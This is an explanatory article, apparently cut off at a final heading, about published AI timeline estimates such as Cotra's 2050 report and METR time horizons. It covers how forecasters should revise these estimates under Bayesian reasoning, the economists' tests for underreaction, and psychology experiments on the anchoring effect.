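# Published Estimates as Anchors for AI Timelines, and Whether Researchers Revise Them

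## What an AI timeline is, and three meanings of "anchor"

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated milestone, given as a set of probabilities. Governments, companies and funders use timelines to judge how soon they need to be ready. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that published timelines shifted over about five years from the middle of the century towards the near term. The shift appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power.

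People who make such forecasts often start from someone else's published estimate. The best-known example is a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gave a central estimate of about 2050. To judge whether forecasters revise such an estimate properly when AI surprises them, we need to know what a timeline contains and which milestone it refers to.

### Median, mode and tail

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2040 and 75% by the end of 2060. Her median date is 2040, because she thinks the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by then, but she doesn't necessarily expect it in that year. If she spreads her probability evenly within each period, she gives each year up to 2030 a 2.5% chance, each year of the following decade 4%, and each year after that 1.25%. Her modal date, the single most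 likely year, therefore probably falls in the 2030s, some way before her median. A newspaper that contrasts one person's "2035" with another's "2040" may be comparing a mode with a median, and the two people may not disagree.

The remaining 25% is the tail, the chance that the milestone comes after 2060 or never. A tail often reflects forecasters' doubt about their own reasoning more than a specific account of slow progress. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* bases its case for dates past 2045 mostly on "residual uncertainty" that the writer is wrong about everything, plus some allowance for the smart people who expect slow change. Tails are also a reason to quote medians, because a forecast that includes some chance of "never" has no average date.

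*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, asked each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities. Three points don't determine a full curve, so the researchers fitted a smooth one (a gamma distribution) to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The "50% by" year reported in headlines therefore depends partly on those choices.

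Conditions attached to a question matter too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Those figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80%. Without that assumption the chance by 2050 is nearer 40%, and the even-odds year slips to roughly 2057. (This is rough arithmetic, since the median answers to two questions need not belong to the same person.)

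### Which milestone?

Cotra's report concerns transformative AI, meaning software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra explained in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that economic growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution to roughly 1% after it, and that she had in mind AI capable of another tenfold acceleration. The term came from the funder Open Philanthropy, which found that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood it, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had made the comparison sound more modest than it is.

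Grace and colleagues asked about two other milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do any task to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when the same holds for every occupation. For both, respondents were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. The two dates ought to be close, since an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap of almost seventy years, though they suspect the wording of the questions.

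The Forecasting Research Institute's panel surveys experts and superforecasters (people chosen for a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments). Its definition of AGI has more conditions. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A system that costs three times as much as a person and can't do physical work could therefore count as AGI for the panel but fall well short of HLMI.

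Two people who agree about the future of AI can still give dates more than twenty years apart if they are asked about different milestones. Suppose both think AI will outdo professionals at nearly all desk work in 2032, robots will master wiring and plumbing in 2045, and firms will need until 2055 to reorganise around these machines. One would say 2032 if asked about the panel's AGI, and the other would say 2045 or later if asked about HLMI, which includes physical tasks. Both would say 2055 or later if asked when the economy will be growing ten times as fast.

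Sarma and colleagues sort such targets into three stages: a capability exists somewhere, organisations put it to use, and society measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. People disagree about how far apart the stages will be. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The stages are also easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues themselves describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's instruction about feasibility excluded.

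In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people try to date in AI timelines, including the arrival of a particular capability, AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and human extinction.

Forecasts can also differ when they use the same definition. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares several groups of forecasters who used one four-part definition of AGI from the forecasting platform Metaculus. It reports that superforecasters asked in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, while Metaculus users in February 2026 gave the same chance by 2029. Part of that gap reflects developments in AI between the two forecasts, and part reflects who was answering, since Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

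### Three meanings of "anchor"

In psychology, an anchor is a number that pulls people's estimates towards it, even when it has nothing to do with the question. This pull is called the *anchoring effect*. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) as one of several mental shortcuts that usually serve people well but lead to predictable errors. In their best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The wheel gave them no information about the United Nations, so the whole difference is error.

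A *published anchor* is an estimate in print that other people take as the starting point for their own. Holden Karnofsky, summarising Cotra's report for lay readers on his blog Cold Takes, called it, with some caveats, the forecast he found most informative for transformative AI. Starting there isn't irrational, because the report contains data and arguments, and a reader who moves towards its date may have learned something from them. The wheel is therefore a poor guide to published forecasts. Any movement towards a random number is a mistake, but we can't call movement towards a serious estimate too large without knowing how much trust the estimate deserved. If someone reads "2050" and then answers "2048", we can't tell from the answer alone whether she weighed the report or merely drifted towards the number.

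A *biological anchor* is a quantity used in a model. To guess how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, Cotra used quantities from biology, such as estimates of the computing capacity of the human brain. She then projected when that much computation would be available. "Anchor" here means a reference point and doesn't imply any psychological effect.

All three meanings of "anchor" are relevant to one report. It used biological anchors to reach a median estimate of about 2050, which then became a published anchor for other people. Whether that estimate also had an anchoring effect on them, beyond what the report's arguments justified, is an empirical question.

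### The time horizon

Anyone who starts from a published date needs evidence that could change her estimate. Much of the recent argument depends on one measure, the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, and rated nearly all of them by how long skilled people took to complete them. One task, which takes a person about 56 minutes, is to work out from example files how to convert data from one format to another, then write a Python script that does it.

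They then ran AI models on the tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

*p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%. So *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length, in human time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

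The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes through 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon is four to six times as long. If the ratio is five, a model with a 50% horizon of exactly 56 minutes, which has an even chance of completing the conversion script, has an 80% horizon of about 11 minutes. That is slightly longer than another task in the suite, a nine-minute bug fix in the input files of a molecular simulation. On an eight-hour task in the suite, the same curve gives the model about a 14% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues found that both horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, so the choice between them hardly affects the trend. The choice matters a great deal for comparing levels, because headlines usually use the 50% figure while forecasting questions sometimes use the 80% one.

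A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work on its own, since models usually finish such tasks much faster. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

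The measure is also rougher than the chart suggests. One of its main authors, writing for METR (2026), gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. He added that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that the 80% figure is not a fully independent measurement, because a curve with two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

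By 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks, and METR warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update also included tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

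None of this yields a timeline by itself. A forecaster still has to decide how long a time horizon her milestone requires and whether the doublings will speed up. According to METR, changing one parameter that governs this speed-up in a prominent model can move the predicted date of the first automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

### Did forecasts move, did they move enough, and what moved them?

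Suppose the forecaster with a median of 2040 changes it to 2037 after a new time-horizon result. Her two dated answers are enough to show that her forecast moved, provided the milestone and the wording stayed the same.

We can't tell from the two answers alone whether her date moved enough. Three years might be too little, about right or too much, depending on how strongly she had expected the result and how much it bears on her milestone. Someone who had already expected rapid progress may have good reason to leave her date unchanged.

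She may have changed her forecast because she studied the result, or because she heard that a colleague she respects had moved his to 2037. Her new forecast looks the same either way. But if many people follow the same colleague, their agreement adds little to what he already knew.

All three questions came up together in November 2026, when a METR report on AI research inside Anthropic led many people to shorten their timelines. Mowshowitz thought the direction was right, but wrote that many of the revisions looked like people "fixing their failure to update previously". He asked why anyone had needed to hear it from METR staff before believing what AI companies were already saying about their own pace. On his reading, forecasts had moved too little before, and some people were now revising because of who was speaking, when the evidence should have persuaded them earlier. He offered this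 as an impression, without measurements, and also worried that some people were now going too far.

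## Theory: how far should new evidence move a forecast?

To call a revision too small, we need some idea of the right size. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, gives how far evidence should change someone's beliefs, based on what she believed before and how strongly each of her hypotheses predicted that evidence. People who reason this way are called Bayesians. Nobody follows the rule exactly, but we can use it to work out which complaints about forecasters can be right and what we'd need to know to check them.

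### From evidence to a median date

Suppose a forecaster has two hypotheses about AI progress. She gives 30% to a fast trend and 70% to a slow one. Then a test result comes in. She would have given it a 60% chance if the trend were fast and a 20% chance if it were slow, so the result is three times likelier under the fast trend. That factor of three is the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule multiplies her old odds by it:

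$$\frac{P(\text{fast}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{slow}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{fast})}{P(\text{slow})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{fast})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{slow})}=\frac{30}{70}\times 3=\frac{90}{70}$$

Odds of 90 to 70 make the fast trend 90/160 likely, or 56%.

The effect on her median date depends on the dates each trend implies. Suppose that under the fast trend the milestone is equally likely in any year from 2031 to 2040, and under the slow trend in any year from 2041 to 2075. Before the result, she put 30% on the years up to 2040 and 2% on each year after that, so her median was the end of 2050. After it, she puts 56% on the years up to 2040, so a single result of moderate strength has moved her median eleven years earlier, to late 2039.

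A second, independent result of the same strength would move her odds to 270 to 70 and raise the probability of the fast trend to 79%, but her median would move less than three years, to early 2037. She would have responded correctly both times. The first result moved her median so far because it raised the probability of the fast trend past 50%, which made the median jump from one group of dates to the other. How many years someone's median moves is therefore a poor guide to how seriously she took the evidence.

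### Why an impressive result can be weak evidence

Evidence moves a forecast only to the extent that the competing hypotheses give it different probabilities. Suppose a new model does very well on exam questions, a result the forecaster considered 95% likely under the fast trend and 90% likely under the slow one. The likelihood ratio is barely above one, so her probability for the fast trend rises only from 30% to 31%, and her date hardly moves.

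Several of the hypotheses in Cotra's report predicted the same things about the early 2020s, so seeing those things happen does little to distinguish between them. On one view, training a transformative AI takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. On another, it takes far more, because the AI has to learn from long tasks and each attempt at a long task uses a lot of computation. Both views predict rapid improvement on short tasks. The second predicts that competence over weeks or months comes much later, whereas on the first it may take little extra training once a model is good at short tasks. Progress from short tasks to long ones with unexpectedly little computation would therefore favor the first view. A time horizon is closer to the right kind of evidence than an exam score, but a result on the existing trend should do little to change the forecast of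 someone who already believed in the trend.

A forecaster can abuse this argument by claiming after every result that she had already allowed for it. The report's hypotheses also contained few definite predictions about systems well short of human ability, so it's hard to say how much progress from short to long tasks would have been surprising. The only real protection is to write down expectations before seeing the results.

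People seem to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found this pattern using a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets. If it carries over to AI, the same person could move her forecast date a little too much after each product launch and much too little after a result that strongly favors one of her hypotheses over another.

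### Four ways to revise a published estimate

A forecaster who starts from a published model can respond to progress in four ways, not all of which move the forecast date in the same direction.

A forecaster can correct an input to her model. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares later measurements with the growth in effective compute assumed by Cotra's report and a related model by Tom Davidson. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. The models assumed it would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in algorithmic efficiency, which roughly tripled each year instead of growing by the assumed 30% or so. If the milestone requires a trillion times more effective compute, reaching it would take about 22 years at the assumed rate and under 12 at the measured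 rate, with each rate held constant. When John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

She can also keep the inputs and reweight the hypotheses, as in the example of the two trends. The grounds for reweighting are often disputed. For example, machine learning needed far more examples than people do, which was one reason to doubt that a brain's lifetime of computation would be enough. Models that learn from a handful of examples weaken that reason, but perhaps by less than it seems, because bees can do the same and nobody expects them to plan for the long term. Reweighting need not change the date much either. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that dropping every anchor except the most plausible one barely changes the model's forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

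People most easily forget the third response. If a hypothesis says that some amount of computation is enough, and developers pass that amount without reaching the milestone, a forecaster should remove the hypothesis and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. Suppose a report from 2020 spreads its probability over five thresholds and assumes that effective compute will grow tenfold every two years, but it grows tenfold every year instead. By 2026 effective compute has grown by six factors of ten, and developers have passed two thresholds without reaching the milestone.

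| Factors of ten needed | Weight in 2020 | Year reached, as assumed in 2020 | Weight in 2026 | Year reached if fast growth continues | Year reached if growth returns to the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 2026 | 0 | passed | passed |
| 6 | 20% | 2032 | 0 | passed | passed |
| 9 | 30% | 2038 | 43% | 2029 | 2032 |
| 12 | 25% | 2044 | 36% | 2032 | 2038 |
| 15 | 15% | 2050 | 21% | 2035 | 2044 |

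In 2020 her median was the nine-factor threshold, which she expected developers to reach in 2038. Developers have since passed two thresholds that held 30% of the probability, so she removes them and divides each remaining weight by 0.7, which moves the median up to the twelve-factor threshold. If fast growth continues, her median date is 2032. If she had corrected the growth rate but forgotten to remove the old thresholds, it would have been 2029. If she thinks growth will now fall back to the old rate, it is still 2038, even though progress over the past six years was twice as fast as she expected.

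Rapid progress is some evidence for later dates, because each computation threshold that developers pass without reaching the milestone leaves one fewer way for it to be near. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* applies this to Cotra's report when it rules out the hypothesis that an AI need only plan over seconds, since existing models already manage most tasks of that length. In practice, a forecaster should usually cut the weight on a passed threshold sharply, but not to zero, because having enough computation doesn't mean that anyone has worked out how to use it.

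Finally, she can abandon the model. Bayes' rule as used so far can't tell her when to do this, because it only shares out probability among the hypotheses she started with. If all of them predicted the evidence badly, the least bad one still wins. The remedy is to reserve some probability for "none of these". Suppose she gives 90% to the model being broadly right and 10% to its being wrong in some way she can't specify. Then something happens to which the model gave a 2% chance and the vague alternative 20%. The odds become 90 × 2 to 10 × 20, or 180 to 200, and she should now think the model more likely wrong than right. (The 20% is the weak point here, since vague alternatives rarely come with definite predictions.)

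The critic Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted Cotra's whole method dropped, partly because he expected some new approach to AI to make its calculations irrelevant. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that no such approach had appeared by 2026, and concludes that correcting one or two inputs would have given a date in line with current opinion. It also grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI well before 2050. This is decent evidence for repairing the model rather than discarding it, though current opinion may be wrong. Someone who does discard the model still needs a forecast. The post warns against the common next step of treating the model's failure as a reason to expect nothing unusual, because an unreliable model can just as easily give a date that is too late.

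### Conservation of expected evidence

Bayes' rule also limits what a forecaster can expect of her own future opinions. The average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each, must equal the probability she holds now. This is called *conservation of expected evidence*:

$$P(H)=P(E)\,P(H\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,P(H\mid\text{not }E)$$

Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that her 2020 report gave transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. If a forecaster holds that figure and thinks there is an even chance that next year's results will raise it to 25%, there must also be an even chance that the results will lower it to 5%. If the forecaster can't imagine results that would lower it that far, the figure should already be higher than 15%.

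The rule allows her to predict the direction of a revision. She might think it 90% likely that she will rise to 16% and 10% likely that she will fall to 6%, which also averages 15%. A likely small revision in one direction has to be balanced by an unlikely large one in the other. It follows that a forecaster should see at most a one-in-*x* chance that her probability will ever grow *x*-fold. If she is at 15%, she should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 30%.

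The forecaster with two trends follows the rule when she updates her probability for the fast trend. She gave the result a 32% chance of appearing (60% of 30 plus 20% of 70). If it had not appeared, her probability for the fast trend would have dropped to about 18%. The average of 56% and 18%, weighted by the 32% and 68% chances of each outcome, is her original 30%. Her median date does not follow the rule, which applies to probabilities and averages but not to medians. Her median would be late 2039 with the result and late 2054 without it, and the weighted average of those dates is about a year earlier than her original median. A median can also move predictably just because time passes. Someone who gives the milestone a steady 5% chance each year always has a median about thirteen and a half years ahead, so her median date should move back a year for every year that passes without the milestone.

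### Why people break the rule

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, describes a pattern he had noticed in other people and in himself. People become much more worried when a new model comes out, even if it is about as good as everyone expected. He is writing about the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, but the same reasoning applies to timelines.

His explanation is that people may accept in the abstract that AI will improve quickly, while at a gut level they expect life to go on as usual. When they see the improvement, their gut feeling changes, and they revise their forecasts on evidence they had already accepted. In his worked example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, which was then years away, will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her estimate today should be 42%. But if she is asked today, she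 says 10% because the danger feels remote. Or she does the calculation correctly but uses 20% instead of 50%, because she doesn't yet feel the danger, and gets 18%. When the model appears, she jumps to 50%. Someone could make money from this inconsistency. Today she would agree to sell, for $30 if the model turns out scary smart, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because her current 20% estimate makes it worth only $20 in that case, but by the time of the sale she will think it worth $50.

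Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he estimated a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would be developed by 2070 and a 5% chance of catastrophe by then. Those figures imply that once such AI existed, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out all right. On reflection, he expected to feel far less calm than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

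He allows for legitimate exceptions. Suppose a person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to kill her. Her chance of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. She will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10%, even though she still expects to survive. She can therefore predict that she will probably become more worried, but only by two points. A rise to 50% would have to come from something other than the missing sign.

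Forecasters also have to judge whether to trust their later reaction. Someone afraid of flying knows that she'll think a crash much more likely once she's on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now to match. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI, because he will have seen more by then. This seems reasonable for someone who expects to learn from new systems, but less so for someone who expects mainly to be frightened by them.

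In practice, the rule turns "I'll change my mind when I see X" into a question about today's forecast. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 5% chance by 2030 but says she would go to 40% if researchers at METR said it was near. If she thinks there is a 25% chance they will say so, her forecast should already be at least 10%, because 25% of 40% is 10%. Carlsmith advises anyone who discovers that an old estimate was too low to say "oops" and move at once. Holding the new figure down to look consistent with the old one repeats the error.

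### Testing for underreaction

Underreaction means revising a forecast in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants. We usually can't tell how large a revision the evidence warranted, so economists have developed indirect tests, mostly for forecasts of inflation, growth and interest rates.

The simplest test is whether one revision predicts the next. If a forecaster absorbs only part of each piece of news, the rest shows up in her later revisions, so upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions. This test doesn't require knowing the outcome, so it can be applied to milestones that haven't arrived.

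A second test does use outcomes. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, asked whether forecast errors can be predicted from forecast revisions:

$$\text{outcome}-\text{forecast}=\alpha+\beta\,(\text{forecast}-\text{previous forecast})+\text{noise}$$

If forecasters use all their information, *β* is zero, because the latest revision doesn't predict the remaining error. If *β* is positive, outcomes tend to land further in the direction of the revision, so the revision was too small. Suppose a group's average forecast for a benchmark score rises from 40 to 50 and the score comes out at 60. The ten-point revision left a ten-point error, and if that is typical, *β* is 1. In one simple model behind the test, a share *λ* of the group hasn't taken in the news and repeats its old forecast, which gives *β* = *λ*/(1 − *λ*). A *β* of 1 then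 means that half the group was out of date. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread signs of such delays among professional forecasters in the United States and abroad.

An average forecast can underreact to news even when the individual forecasters don't. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) found that individual forecasters typically overreact while the consensus underreacts. This can happen if each forecaster sees a different part of the news. Each responds too strongly to her own part, but the average still moves too little because nobody responds to the parts that only others see. Fuhrer, however, examined individual answers in two surveys of professional forecasters and one of consumers, and found significant underreaction, with forecasts that seemed anchored to a long-run average or some other prominent number. Economists therefore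 disagree about how individuals react, even with decades of data and a new outcome every quarter. If the average forecast in a survey of AI researchers moved too slowly, we would still know little about whether any particular researcher underreacts.

A third approach asks whether someone's beliefs move as much as they should in total. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability *π*, and uncertainty as *π*(1 − *π*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, the two must match on average:

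$$E\Big[\sum_t(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2\Big]=E\big[\pi_{\text{start}}(1-\pi_{\text{start}})-\pi_{\text{end}}(1-\pi_{\text{end}})\big]$$

In their example, someone watches two coin tosses and tracks the chance that both are heads. She starts at 25%, where uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she goes to 50% and then to either zero or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, as the equation requires. Underreacting produces too little movement for the certainty gained, and overreacting produces too much. Over three thousand people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and by this test their forecasts moved about 20% too much, which challenges the assumption that forecasters are naturally slow to update.

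The test has limits for AI timelines, most of which Augenblick and Rabin point out themselves. It can't show that someone moved too little on a single question, because there are always circumstances in which a Bayesian would hardly move. Showing that requires a record of many questions. The test also can't detect when someone misses a piece of evidence altogether, since her beliefs look just like those of a Bayesian who never received it. And it doesn't work on dates alone. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which gives a scale for judging whether a change is large. Expected values have no such scale, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of them, however volatile, could be quite likely for some Bayesian. Testing them requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. A list of someone's median dates is no easier to judge, but a record of the probabilities she gave for events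 happening by 2030 would be usable if it covered enough separate questions.

All these tests also assume that people publish what they believe. *Lumpy Forecasts* (2025) challenges that assumption with a survey of professional inflation forecasters, whose published numbers stay the same for a while and then change sharply. An AI forecaster who leaves "2040" on her website for two years may have changed her mind several times without updating the number.

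### Five revisions in the same direction

People often argue informally that a forecaster who has brought her date forward five times in a row has probably been underreacting to the evidence. If she were using the evidence properly, they reason, each revision would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of five in a row towards earlier dates would be 1/32, about 3%.

Conservation of expected evidence requires the expected revision to be zero, but upward and downward revisions need not be equally likely. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, and a gaffe would reduce them to zero. AI forecasts can follow the same pattern. A forecaster might think AI has a 50% chance of reaching a milestone ten years from now, and that only an obstacle that halts progress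 could prevent it. If the obstacle has the same chance of appearing each year, that chance must be about 6.7%. Each year without an obstacle raises her probability, from 50% to 54%, then 57%, then 62%. Even if she updates correctly, she has a 71% chance of revising upward five years in a row.

How far five revisions in a row towards earlier dates should count against a forecaster therefore depends on the innocent explanation we compare them with. Suppose an underreacting forecaster follows each revision with another in the same direction 80% of the time. Her chance of five in a row towards earlier dates is about 20%. That is more than six times the 3% chance for a forecaster whose revisions are like coin tosses, so the run is fairly good evidence of underreaction against that alternative. But the chance is 71% for a forecaster waiting for an obstacle, and against that alternative the run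 is evidence that she isn't underreacting. The sizes of the revisions would help to separate the cases, since someone waiting for an obstacle should make small revisions and expect a large reversal if one appears. If a forecaster makes large revisions and can't say what would reverse them, the criticism that she underreacts is much harder to answer.

Learning about a long-run trend can produce the same appearance. In *Learning About the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) gave simulated Bayesian forecasters an uncertain model of interest rates and fed them the American data as it came in. The simulated forecasts reproduced the main signs of irrationality that economists had found in real forecasts since the early 1980s. This happened because quarterly changes reveal little about where a variable is heading over decades. Several long-run models fit the recent data about equally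 well, and forecasters who begin with the wrong one correct it very slowly. Farmer and colleagues also generated artificial data, so that they knew the true process. Forecasters whose starting beliefs were centred on the truth showed neither underreaction nor overreaction. Those who began by assuming that changes would fade faster than they did seemed to underreact, and those who began with the opposite error seemed to overreact, even after seventy years of data.

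The starting beliefs in that study were reasonable, because interest rates had been stable under the gold standard and their later rise and fall was outside past experience. Someone who in 2020 expected a burst of AI progress to fade, as earlier bursts had, was in a similar position. But Farmer and colleagues also note that people learn quickly when a pattern is regular and repeats. A reasonable starting belief is therefore a better excuse for doubts about the long-run path of AI than for repeated surprise at a benchmark that has risen steadily for years.

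Adding more forecasters helps less than it seems to. If chance alone made each revision equally likely to go either way, it could not plausibly explain twenty independent forecasters each revising five times in the same direction. But AI forecasters watch the same models, read the same charts and read each other's work. If progress in the early 2020s was faster than the evidence in 2020 gave anyone reason to expect, that one surprise moved all twenty forecasts, so their shared record is closer to one case than to twenty. Independent evidence would have to come from forecasts on many different questions, including some where progress turned out slower than expected.

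### When it is reasonable to start from a published number

Bayes' rule doesn't specify where a starting probability should come from, and a careful report is a better source than a guess. Borrowing from a report makes particular sense for a forecaster who already reasoned along similar lines but had never done the calculations. How much weight she gives the report should depend on how accurate she thinks it is. Suppose her own estimate is 2035 and the report's is 2050. If she thinks both are typically wrong by ten years, and for unrelated reasons, she should say 2042 or 2043. If she thinks the report is typically wrong by twenty years and her own estimate by ten, standard statistical weighting (by the inverse square of the typical error) gives the report a fifth of the weight, and she should say 2038. A forecaster who ends up near a published date may have simply weighed the evidence in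 this way.

She then has to adjust only for news that has come out since the report. If she moves her date earlier because language models are improving, and the report had already allowed for that improvement, she counts the same evidence twice. She also double-counts if she treats five colleagues who took their dates from the report as five more reasons to believe it.

A forecaster who starts from a published number is biased by it when her answer depends more on the number than on the reasons behind it. One way to check is to imagine that the report had used equally good arguments and equally uncertain inputs but printed 2080. If she would then have said 2070, with nothing else to justify the difference, the printed number caused it. A more practical check is to see how she responds when the model is corrected. If she trusted Cotra's report for its method, she has a reason to revise her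 forecast when better measurements of the inputs make the method's date a decade or more earlier. She may keep her old date because she now distrusts the method or has other evidence for a late date, but she should be able to say which. If she has no such reason and still says 2050, she is keeping a date that the method no longer supports.

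## Controlled experiments: anchoring, advice and the wording of questions

When a forecaster gives a date close to one she has read, we can't tell why from the date alone. An experimenter can find out more by showing different numbers to randomly chosen groups, because the groups then differ, on average, only in the numbers they saw. Psychologists often measure the effect of those numbers with an *anchoring index*, the gap between the groups' answers divided by the gap between the numbers they saw. The index is zero if people ignore the numbers and 100% if their answers move one for one with them. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, numbers 55 points apart produced median answers 20 points apart, an index of 36%. *Judgment under Uncertainty* reports that paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

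Dates are just as easy to shift. Russo and Schoemaker had college-educated people work out a date from their own telephone numbers, decide whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after it, and then estimate the year. Their estimates followed the telephone numbers. (The right answer is 451.)

Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the largest review of this research, combined 2,601 measurements and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, about 80% of people who see a high number will answer above the average of those who see a low one. The effect remained large after the reviewers allowed for journals' preference for positive results. It varied widely between experiments and was weaker or absent when the number was random, when people had an incentive to be accurate or when someone had tried to correct the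 bias.

The most famous demonstration of anchoring, the wheel of fortune, uses a relatively weak type of anchor. A number that looks relevant, such as a published AI timeline, has a stronger effect, though people also have better reason to follow it.

Anchoring also seems to depend on whether people compare the number with their own answer. In the classic experiments they do, because the experimenter first asks whether the true value is higher or lower. The psychology blog Replication Index discusses "incidental" anchoring, in which people see a number but aren't asked to compare it with anything, and cites a replication that found an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations. A meta-analysis corrected for publication bias gave a different result, so the question is still open. If the replication is right, someone who scrolls past "2050" in a headline probably won't be influenced much by it.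 But if a colleague asks "Do you think it'll be sooner or later than 2050?", the situation is much like the wheel experiment, because the person has to make a comparison.

### Why an earlier number pulls

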